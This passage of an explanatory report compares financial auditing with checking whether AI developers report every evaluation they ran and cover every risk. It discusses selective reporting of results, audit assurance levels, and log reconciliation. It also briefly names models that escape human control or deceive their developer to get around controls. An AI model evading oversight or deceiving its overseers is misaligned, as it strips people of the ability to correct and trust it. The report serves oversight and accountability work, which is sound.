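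The 33% includes frauds that anyone uncovered, and it mixes invented sales with missing debts, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure how often auditors detect omissions. The lawsuits come closest to covering omissions, because investors can sue over information that a company failed to disclose. In an earlier set of such lawsuits collected by the same researchers, 35% concerned a failure to tell investors about an underlying violation of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, had broken no accounting rule but hadn't told shareholders that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's.

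The researchers argue that many failures to disclose probably stayed hidden at the former Andersen clients, just as a new auditor checking Sotheby's books would have had little chance of discovering its secret agreement with Christie's. The 47% in the table is therefore too high, though nobody can tell from these data by how much, and it isn't good evidence that failures to disclose come to light more often than accounting errors.

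All of this concerns audits before Sarbanes-Oxley, and Dyck and colleagues say they can't determine whether the law reduced the problem.

### Lawsuits that companies later lose

Lost lawsuits might offer a clearer test, because the loss eventually becomes known whether or not the company had warned anyone. If a company pays $4 million in 2026, a researcher can look up what its 2024 accounts said about the case.

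A later loss doesn't prove an earlier omission. Suppose 100 companies each face a lawsuit that they have a 20% chance of losing. Under the accounting rules, all of them should describe the case in the notes and record no debt. About 20 will lose. A researcher who looked only at those 20 would find that none had recorded a debt, even though they had all followed the rules.

To show that companies were leaving out too much, a researcher would need to know what the companies believed at the time. If companies lost 60% of the lawsuits in which they had put their chance of losing at 20%, their estimates would look biased. But those estimates are usually in confidential legal advice, and companies settle many cases for reasons that have little to do with their chances in court.

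### What inspectors find

Audit regulators and professional bodies inspect auditors' files, so they can find poor work even when no scandal has followed. ACCA's December 2023 summary of recent reviews focused on completeness, which it called a common issue that it had raised before. It described auditors who looked for missing debts among the recorded ones, who treated a small balance as low risk without asking what might be missing from it, or who relied on comparing a client's sales with its tax returns. That comparison is weak evidence if the client prepared both from the same records, because a sale missing from those records will be missing from both.

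ACCA did not say what share of files had these faults. Other regulators' findings are less specific to omissions. In 2022 the SEC's accounting staff wrote that PCAOB inspections consistently found weak responses to the risk of fraud. Some auditors had only asked questions. The UK's Financial Reporting Council listed a lack of scepticism, the risk of fraud and insufficient evidence among the recurring themes of the audit investigations it concluded in the year to March 2026. It did not list completeness separately.

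Investigators can also face missing evidence. The Financial Reporting Council reported that one audit firm had deleted a potentially substantial number of its audit team's emails after an investigation began, and had given no adequate explanation.

Inspection results measure the quality of the auditor's work, not whether the accounts were complete, so even an exact count of deficient audit files wouldn't show how many debts auditors had missed.

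The Financial Reporting Council says that its investigations don't reperform the audit or assess every part of it. A regulator could better estimate how often omissions escape auditors by choosing companies at random, including ones that nobody suspects, and paying a second team to repeat the search for missing debts. If the second team found a material omission at 6 of 200 companies, the rate among all companies would probably be between about 1% and 6%, not counting omissions that a second search can't find.

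## Checking that an AI developer reported every evaluation it ran

AI developers run tests, called *evaluations*, to find out what their models can do and how they behave. For example, to learn whether a model could help a hacker, a developer might give it 100 exercises in breaking into computers and count how many it solves. Developers publish many of their results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. Some also publish *risk reports*, which use the results and other evidence to argue how dangerous their models are.

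Suppose a developer runs the hacking exercises five times, and the model solves 12, 14, 15, 17 and 22 of them. If the system card reports only the 12, that result is accurate, but the model looks less capable of hacking than it is. An *AI evaluation attestation* is an outside party's signed conclusion on a developer's statement about its own evaluations. Readers would want that conclusion to cover the four missing results as well as the reported one.

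A set of evaluations can be "complete" in two senses. *Reporting completeness* is whether the developer reported every relevant evaluation it ran and every result it obtained. *Risk coverage* is whether the evaluations addressed every risk that matters. A developer that ran 50 evaluations and published all 50 has reported completely, even if it never tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

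Reporting completeness is the easier of the two to check. Every run happened on a particular date, usually on a computer that kept some record of it, so a full set of runs exists even if nobody has listed them.

The outside party still needs a rule for what counts as an evaluation, as a financial auditor needs accounting rules to decide what counts as a debt. Five attempts at the same exercises could count as one evaluation or five. Developers also test many unfinished versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, and an engineer may type a few questions into one to see whether it works. A workable rule might cover every run that produced a score, on the released model or on any version from the last three months of training, whoever ran it. Other rules would also work, as long as the developer must choose one before it sees the results.

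### Evidence of selective reporting

The best-known evidence that developers choose which results to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could enter several variants of a model privately, look at the scores and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

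Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the published number even if all the variants are equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level.

The paper shows that developers will run many private tests and publish selectively when the rules let them, as the leaderboard's did. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the findings. The leaderboard also ranks models by popularity rather than testing their safety, so the paper doesn't show how often developers hide dangerous results. On a test of a dangerous skill, developers would have a reason to publish the lowest score instead of the highest.

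Outsiders can seldom check a published score against another source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of those differences probably reflect different test settings, so they don't prove that anyone reported results selectively.

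Nobody can find an unpublished result by searching a database of published ones, just as an auditor can't find a bill missing from the ledger by sampling the ledger. Reuel and colleagues address this problem in a draft checklist, which they based on a review of 52 papers and are already using to gather experts' views. It includes questions about the *file drawer*, scientists' term for studies left unpublished, often because the results were disappointing. One question is "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Another is what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication, and how the evaluators dealt with the risk of selective reporting.

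Those are the right questions, but the developer answers them itself, and a developer that hid a run can also deny it.

Reports by specialist evaluators often leave out context that readers need. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and colleagues, scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered various items, and contextual details averaged 0.86. Six reports described some form of review, and four stated whether anyone had done a peer review or quality check before publication.

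Omissions can also come from carelessness. In its February 2026 risk report, the AI developer Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests.

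### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. These audits would cover safety and security in general, so each level addresses more than whether the developer reported every evaluation.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Omissions it can detect | Omissions it can miss | Rough cost |
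|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Largely the company's own statements, plus tests of one system over weeks or a few months | Glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Mainly direct evidence gathered over months, including samples of test logs, computing records and interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
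| 3: High | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

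Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

A level 1 auditor is much like a financial auditor who has little more than a signed letter from management. The AI auditor tests the model and might find that it can write working attack code when the system card suggests it can't. But if the developer left a run off its list, the auditor has no independent way to notice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count work at this level as an audit.

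At level 2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's evaluations, which can expose a cherry-picked score. The model in the hacking example solved 16 exercises on average, so an auditor who repeated the test would probably get more than the published 12 and could ask how many times the developer had run it.

Suppose the same developer also tested whether the model could write convincing scam emails, disliked the result and left the test out of its report. An auditor could reproduce every published score and never learn about that test. To find omitted tests, the auditor has to start with records of what the developer ran and look for each run in the report. Level 2 includes access to some of those records, but the auditor has to use them this way to detect omissions. One of the model conclusions that Brundage and colleagues offer for level 2, that the auditor reproduced the company's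 evaluations, could be true even if the developer had hidden half of them.

### Which audit tools carry over

Some tools that financial auditors use to search for omissions already appear in proposals for AI auditing. The other entries in this table are inferences from how financial audits work.

| Financial audit | AI evaluations | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Representation letter | A signed statement that the developer has listed every run | Brundage and colleagues include written statements by the company; a statement about every run is an inference |
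| Search of later payments and delivery records | Comparing the list with job logs, computing records and contractors' invoices | Brundage and colleagues propose checks on computing records; matching individual runs and invoices is an inference |
| Confirmations from suppliers and banks | Asking outside testers directly what they ran | Inference |
| Review of events after the year-end | Checking papers, incidents and fixes after release for signs of earlier tests | Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after incidents and releases; using them to find omitted runs is an inference |
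| Qualified opinion or disclaimer | A qualified conclusion, or none, when the developer refuses access | Brundage and colleagues, who cite the auditing standards |

METR has already used something similar to a signed statement. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

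A statement on reporting completeness would be more specific. The head of evaluations and a senior executive could confirm that the list covers every run, including those by contractors and those the company considers failed or unimportant. As with access to board minutes, this statement should have no materiality threshold.

As with any such statement, executives can only confirm what they know, and at a large developer hundreds of engineers may be able to start a test. The statement might also carry less legal risk than a letter to a financial auditor. The SEC's rule against misleading auditors concerns accountants and financial reporting, so a developer would probably need to accept liability under a contract or some other law.

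**Reconciliation.** An auditor can use job logs, which record the programs run on a company's computers, as a reciprocal population, picking evaluations from the logs and checking that they appear on the developer's list. Brundage and colleagues describe a related method called *compute accounting*, in which auditors track a company's computing power to verify that the company used it as described. They mention it mostly as a way to find large undisclosed training runs, and warn that it is technically difficult.

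Total chip-hours are too coarse a measure for finding unreported evaluations, which can use a tiny share of them. Suppose a developer uses 10 million chip-hours in a quarter and the auditor can account for all but 0.1%. The remaining 10,000 chip-hours would be enough for 200 hacking tests of 50 chip-hours each. The auditor therefore has to match individual jobs to entries on the list.

Some evaluations leave few traces in the computing records. If a developer pays a contractor to see whether 40 volunteers do better at laboratory tasks with a model's help, the volunteers' questions will look like ordinary use of the model. An auditor could still find the evaluation through the contractor's invoice or the payments to the volunteers.

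The evaluator can write directly to the developer's outside testers. As when an auditor writes to a company's suppliers, an open question such as "What did you test, and when?" is better than a request to confirm a figure. The evaluator should take the testers' names from the developer's payment records as well as its list of testers, because the list may be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessments usually take place under strict confidentiality, and that the public sometimes never learns who did them. The developer would therefore have to release its testers from their confidentiality agreements before they could reply.

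**Events after release.** Financial auditors check payments made in January to find debts that a company owed in December but didn't record. An evaluator could likewise check what a developer publishes and repairs in the months after a release. If a model comes out on June 1 and the developer's researchers publish a paper in August with results from a May test that isn't on the developer's list of evaluations, that is good evidence of an omission. A repair in the first week of June is weaker evidence, because the developer might have learned of the flaw from an unreported test or from a customer who had just found it. If an outsider discovers a new danger in August, that doesn't by itself show that the developer had tested for it.

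Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cite ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105 as precedents. Those standards are more cautious than that phrase suggests. A financial auditor who can't get the evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't conclude that the missing records contain something bad. An AI evaluator would do well to follow the standards and write, "The developer refused to show us its job logs, so we can't say whether its list is complete." That statement is accurate and easy to defend, and readers can draw their own inferences from it.

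Another tool, borrowed from science, is *preregistration*, in which researchers record what they will test and how they will judge the results before they start. Both Brundage and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues recommend it. A developer could enter each planned run in a numbered register kept by an outsider, so that a run with no published result would leave a visible gap. If the plan is sensitive, the developer can publish a *hash* of it, a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but anyone who later sees the plan can check that nobody has changed it. Like a charity's numbered, sealed collecting tins, preregistration has to be in place before the runs begin. It also doesn't reveal tests that an engineer runs without registering them.

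### A worked example

A developer releases a model on June 1 and lists 42 evaluations it has run on the model and its checkpoints since March 1. It signs a statement that the list is complete. An outside evaluator obtains the job logs for the same period and finds 57 evaluation jobs.

The evaluator first matches the list to the logs line by line. All 42 reported runs appear in the logs, which leaves 15 jobs that aren't on the list:

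57 − 42 = 15

Subtracting the totals gives the correct number of unmatched jobs only because every reported run matches a job in the logs. If two of the 42 reported runs had come from a contractor's computers and weren't in the logs, 17 logged jobs would be unmatched, but subtracting the totals would give only 15.

The developer says that seven of the 15 were aborted and five were duplicates. The evaluator has to test those explanations, because either label could hide an unwelcome result. A job that crashed three minutes into a six-hour test probably produced nothing useful, but one that an engineer stopped after five and a half hours may have produced nearly all its results, and the engineer may have stopped it because of them.

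A true duplicate uses the same test, the same version of the model and the same settings as a reported run. Even then, its score matters. If the reported run solved 18% of the exercises and the "duplicate" solved 31%, the developer has two results and has published the lower one. In this case the evaluator reads the error messages and stored outputs, and is satisfied with all 12 explanations:

15 − 12 = 3

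Three of the 57 jobs, about 5%, remain unexplained. The evaluator needs to know what each one was, even though they are a small share of the total. One hidden result showing that the model can help someone build a weapon would outweigh 42 harmless ones, and a developer that wanted to hide something would choose the worst result.

The first job was an engineer's trial of new scoring software on an older model, so it doesn't belong on the list. The second tested whether a late checkpoint could find flaws in banking software. That checkpoint scored higher than the version in the system card, but the engineer who ran the test moved to another team before anyone wrote up the result. The developer adds this test to the list. The third job ran for four hours in May, but its outputs are gone and nobody remembers it.

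The evaluator's conclusion depends largely on why the evidence for the third job is missing.

| What happened to the outputs | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The company routinely deletes outputs after 30 days | A qualified conclusion that explains how the missing result could affect the published findings |
| The company still has them but won't hand them over | Ordinarily no conclusion on completeness |
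| The evaluator recovers them, and they contradict the system card, but the company won't publish the result | A conclusion that the developer's statement is wrong |

If the company deleted the outputs routinely, the evaluator might write: "Except for the possible effect of one four-hour run in May, whose results no longer exist, the developer has reported every evaluation in its job logs." That gives readers more information than a clean conclusion or a vague warning would.

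It was also worth checking all 57 jobs, because a random sample of ten would have had only about a 45% chance of including at least one of these three. Checking 57 jobs might take a few days, and even a few thousand would be manageable with software that matches most of them automatically.

The job logs could be incomplete too, so the evaluator compares them with the bill from the company that rents out the computers. If the bill shows 10,000 chip-hours on the computers used for evaluations, but the 57 jobs add up to only 9,400, the evaluator has to ask about the other 600. The evaluator also checks the contractors' invoices against the list of evaluations. An $80,000 invoice for "model testing, April" that matches nothing on the list would mean that at least one evaluation is missing from it.

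An employee could still have run a short test from a laptop, through the connection ordinary customers use, and told nobody. The evaluator couldn't distinguish that test from normal use in any of these records. The evaluator's conclusion should state which records it covers, as the one above does, and shouldn't claim that no other test took place.

### What outside evaluators can see today

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider's access can vary. For METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR could therefore have learned of an omitted run only if a document or an employee mentioned it. The February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review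 whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less information when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

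Anthropic now gives outside evaluators better terms. On October 15, 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains, but it can require them to redact some sensitive material.

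Those redactions mattered in November, when METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it saw benchmark scores for internal models, computing figures and forecasts for a future model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

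METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

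Unlike a scope limitation, the redactions didn't weaken the basis for METR's conclusions, because METR had seen the evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what they can't see. Investors place similar trust in financial auditors, whose working papers are confidential, but they can read the full financial statements, and PCAOB inspectors can examine the auditor's files. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a comparable inspector for AI auditors. They also suggest that company boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the unredacted reports. That would let someone other than the developer and its evaluator check whether the redactions hid anything that changes the conclusion.

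METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

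The missing uncertainty mattered, unlike the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2, because the speed of research bears on a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. No evaluation run was missing. METR could see the problem because it had both versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend comparing public with private documents as one safeguard against selective disclosure.

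The agreed scope of an evaluator's work could matter more than redactions. An evaluator who may examine only the evaluations the developer has reported can't investigate three unexplained jobs in a log. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to change the scope as they go, since important problems may appear only after work begins.

In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR did not attest that Anthropic had reported every evaluation. But evaluators who already work inside a company and have its job logs could reconcile the developer's reported runs with those logs with little extra work. For each new model, they could then publish how many runs the developer reported, how many the evaluators found and how many nobody could explain. Those three numbers would be of almost no use to competitors, so a developer would find it hard to justify redacting them.

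## Why an audit cannot show that every AI risk was tested

An outside evaluator can match every job in a developer's computer logs to the developer's list of evaluations and still learn nothing about tests that were never run. For example, if nobody at the company asked whether its model could persuade lonely users to hand over their savings, there would be no logged job, invoice, or score for the evaluator to find.

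Checking that every AI risk was tested is much harder than checking that financial statements are complete. A financial auditor looking for missing debts has accounting rules that define a debt, suppliers who eventually ask for their money, and a currency to measure what is missing. An evaluator looking for untested AI risks has, at best, weak versions of these.

### No agreed list of risks

Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading developers to cover four categories of risk. *Intentional misuse* means people using a model to do harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. *Unintended system behaviour* means the model doing harm that nobody wanted, such as deleting important files or escaping human control. *Information security* covers theft and tampering, and *emergent social phenomena* covers problems such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They also rate how fully existing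 documents cover each category.

| Risk category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

Some of these ratings look generous compared with the legal texts. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. That requirement doesn't mention theft of customers' data, which Brundage and colleagues include in their security category.

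SB 53 also covers misuse narrowly. It concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. A hacker who directs the model through each step of a cyberattack may therefore fall outside the definition. So would 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, despite costing victims $2 billion in total.

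New York uses the same definition, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that a developer must always assess: weapons of the kinds California lists, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other dangers, such as child sexual abuse material and harm to public mental health, are only examples that the developer has to draw on when it compiles its own list. "Fully" in the table therefore means that the Code extends to a category, not that every developer must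 test for everything in it.

Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident that involved the most advanced general-purpose AI and did very significant harm. This is a useful check, but a database of past incidents can't include dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and they expect the right scope to change over time.

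### Nobody asks to be paid

A supplier whose bill is missing from the accounts will usually complain, and the longer nobody complains, the less likely it is that a bill is missing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company owes a certain supplier money, and that 95% of unpaid suppliers would ask for it within a year. If a year passes in silence, the chance falls to about 5%:

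(50% × 5%) ÷ (50% × 5% + 50% × 100%) ≈ 5%

Silence is much weaker evidence about an untested AI capability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can help someone attack a water supply, and that if it can, somebody will succeed about once every five years. Even if the model has this capability, the chance of a first year without an attack is about 82%. After a quiet year, the chance that it has the capability has fallen only from 50% to 45%:

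(50% × 82%) ÷ (50% × 82% + 50% × 100%) ≈ 45%

When an attack does happen, investigators may not connect it with the model, because a criminal has no reason to mention having used one.

*Near misses*, in which something goes wrong but nobody gets hurt, could provide earlier evidence, but California does not require developers to report all of them. Amendments to SB 53 limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even when nobody is hurt, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

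The tests other people have run may be the closest equivalent to a reciprocal population. If four of five rival developers check whether their models can sabotage safety research and the fifth doesn't, an evaluator can see the gap by comparing their reports. The EU Code asks developers to use similar sources, including incidents and near misses involving comparable models, research papers and interviews with experts. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't reveal a risk that all five developers have overlooked.

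### No common unit

The auditor in the wholesaler example could add up the missing debts and compare the total with a materiality threshold of £350,000. AI test results can't be added up this way, because one test might measure the share of hacking exercises a model solves and another how often it changes people's minds about a political question. The EU Code lets developers express their estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so readers may not be able to compare two developers' estimates of the same risk.

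SB 53 measures harm in casualties and dollars, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to be "material". Suppose a developer never tested whether its model could help someone start a pandemic that would kill a million people. Two competent experts, neither with much data, could put the chance of this happening at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths would be 100 by the first estimate and one by the second.

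How large a harm must be to count is also a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to another committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

Still, evaluators can manage without a common unit more easily than without a list of risks. The firms that check companies' environmental and social reports don't have to convert injuries at work and tonnes of carbon dioxide into a common unit. They follow ISSA 5000, an international standard that the IAASB issued in 2024 and that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces. The standard requires them to determine materiality for numerical disclosures like these and to "consider" it for disclosures in words. A standard for AI could similarly set a separate threshold for each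 risk.

### Accounting also started without a framework

It may be unfair to expect AI evaluators to have a settled framework already. English judges were ruling on what auditors should have noticed in the 1890s, decades before the profession there published any accounting standards, and the FASB dates only from 1973. Rule-makers are still changing what financial statements must include, as they did when they brought leases onto the balance sheet. If so, evaluators should start with a rough list of AI risks and improve it as they go.

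Standards should help define which AI risks an audit must cover, but the comparison with accounting is weaker than it looks. A Victorian auditor didn't need an accounting standard to know whether a mill owed money for a delivery of cotton, because contract law settled that and the supplier could sue. Standards were needed mainly for harder cases. AI has only the beginnings of a similar core of settled cases, in that the EU Code and both US state laws all include mass-casualty weapons, some kinds of cyberattack and loss of control.

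Accounting rules also improved largely because companies failed and investors lost money. Other safety rules have developed the same way. Brundage and colleagues note that new medicines had to be approved before sale only after sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Waiting for failures would be a terrible way to learn which biological risks belong on the list. People have to identify some of them by imagining what could go wrong, and an auditor can't check whether they have imagined everything.

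### A minimum list in law

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should measure developers against outside standards as well as verify their claims. The case for this is strong. Suppose one developer says it tested its model for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another says only that it tested for cyberattacks. If both statements are true, an evaluator who checks only claims will give both developers a clean conclusion, even though the second did less work.

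However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. They suggest drawing on regulations, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. A company's own commitments are a poor test of what it has left out. If the evaluator's experts write the missing criteria, the evaluator will be judging the developer by the evaluator's own rules. Financial auditors avoid both problems because neither they nor their clients write the accounting rules.

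Lawmakers can help by setting a minimum list of tests. The two US state laws do less of this than they appear to, because they define the danger but let the developer choose the tests. Both require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the assessments it carried out under it. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had followed its framework, but that would show little if the framework required little testing.

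The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may discourage developers from writing ambitious frameworks. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, which allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that runs 18 of the 20 tests it promised could therefore be penalized, while one that promises only ten and runs them all would not be.

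A fixed list can also go out of date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. This duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's approach is better here because a new office in its financial regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's act in annual reports starting in 2028.

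Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, although its framework must describe how it uses third parties. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A journalist or an employee might well expose a broken promise, but is less likely to notice that a framework never mentioned a risk.

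The EU Code gives an evaluator a more definite test, which is whether the developer assessed all four named risks. But developers can choose to meet their legal duties in another way. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was due to begin only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

If a developer skips a risk on the list, it is accountable to the regulator, and an evaluator who failed to notice should be accountable for careless work. If the harm comes from a risk that isn't on the list, both can say they did what the law asked, and complaints should go to the lawmakers. Victims may still be able to sue the developer under other laws, which the RAISE Act leaves in place. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good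 faith. But that rule uses the same narrow definition of catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a false claim to have tested for emotional dependence.

### Tests that the evaluator chooses

An evaluator could also run some tests of its own choice, whatever the developer's risk assessment concludes. Paragraph 18 of ISA 330 similarly requires financial auditors to test every material item directly. ISSA 5000 is weaker, since it only requires the assurance firm to *consider* testing material disclosures directly, and only when the firm is giving reasonable assurance.

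Paragraph 18 works because the accounts already contain a list of material items. An AI evaluator has to think of the risks first. Suppose experts could name 30 plausible risks that a developer hasn't tested, and the model is dangerous in one of those ways. An evaluator with time for three tests, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of testing for that danger. If the test has a 60% chance of revealing it, the overall chance of finding it is 6%.

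Several evaluators would do better than one. If five evaluators each chose three tests independently, the chance that at least one would find the danger would be about 27%. If they divided the risks so that nobody repeated a test, it would be 30%. Experts should also choose tests better than at random. But the calculation assumes that the dangerous risk is among the 30 that somebody could name.

Less structured testing can sometimes find risks that planned tests miss. Brundage and colleagues defend *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, partly because testers without a fixed script may discover problems that nobody had predicted. The EU Code requires developers to include some open-ended testing in their own evaluations, aimed at finding unexpected behaviour. A tester who asks a model for help with an ordinary chemistry problem might notice that it starts suggesting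 ways around export controls. The tester should then have to follow this up, even if the plan doesn't mention export controls, just as a financial auditor must follow up signs of an illegal act.

The Code also gives outsiders a chance to choose their own tests after release. The developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the Code ties this access to the risks the developer has identified, so evaluators who want to study a different risk may not get the version of the model they need.

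Letting evaluators choose tests makes it less clear who is responsible for an untested risk. After an accident, a developer could argue that the evaluator was free to test for the danger and didn't. If courts accepted that argument, evaluators would have good reason to refuse to choose the tests. It would be fairer to treat them like financial auditors, who answer for the quality of their own work. An evaluator who spent every test on trivial risks should have to explain why, but one who made sensible choices and missed the danger shouldn't have to pay for the harm. The developer would remain responsible for releasing a model it hadn't tested.

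### Attesting to how the developer chose its risks

Companies that report on sustainability have a problem much like the developer's. A company could report on hundreds of environmental and social topics, most of which don't matter for its business, so it has to select the material ones. A company that pollutes a river has an incentive to conclude that water isn't material.

Under ISSA 5000, the company, not the assurance firm, selects what to report. Before accepting the work, the firm considers whether the company has a process for making that selection. It also evaluates whether the criteria for judging the report are suitable, which includes being relevant and complete. The company may write some of these criteria. As in a financial audit, the firm can normally presume that a recognised standard-setter's criteria are suitable. Once the work begins, the firm learns how the selection process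 operates and evaluates whether the company's systems are good enough to support the report.

The flowchart in AUASB's *ASSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the Australian edition of ISSA 5000, shows that a material omission counts as a misstatement. Suppose a chemical company leaves water pollution out of its sustainability report, and the assurance firm finds records of solvent in the river below the factory. The firm asks management to add the topic. If management refuses and the omission is material, the firm can't give a clean conclusion.

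European law divides the work similarly but makes the selection process more prominent. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards list topics such as climate change, pollution and the treatment of workers. A company must judge each topic by *double materiality*, which covers the company's effects on people and the environment as well as the topic's effects on the company's finances. The assurance firm then gives a conclusion on the selection process and on whether the report follows the standards. Under ISSA 5000 alone, the firm examines the process mainly to find what might be wrong with the report.

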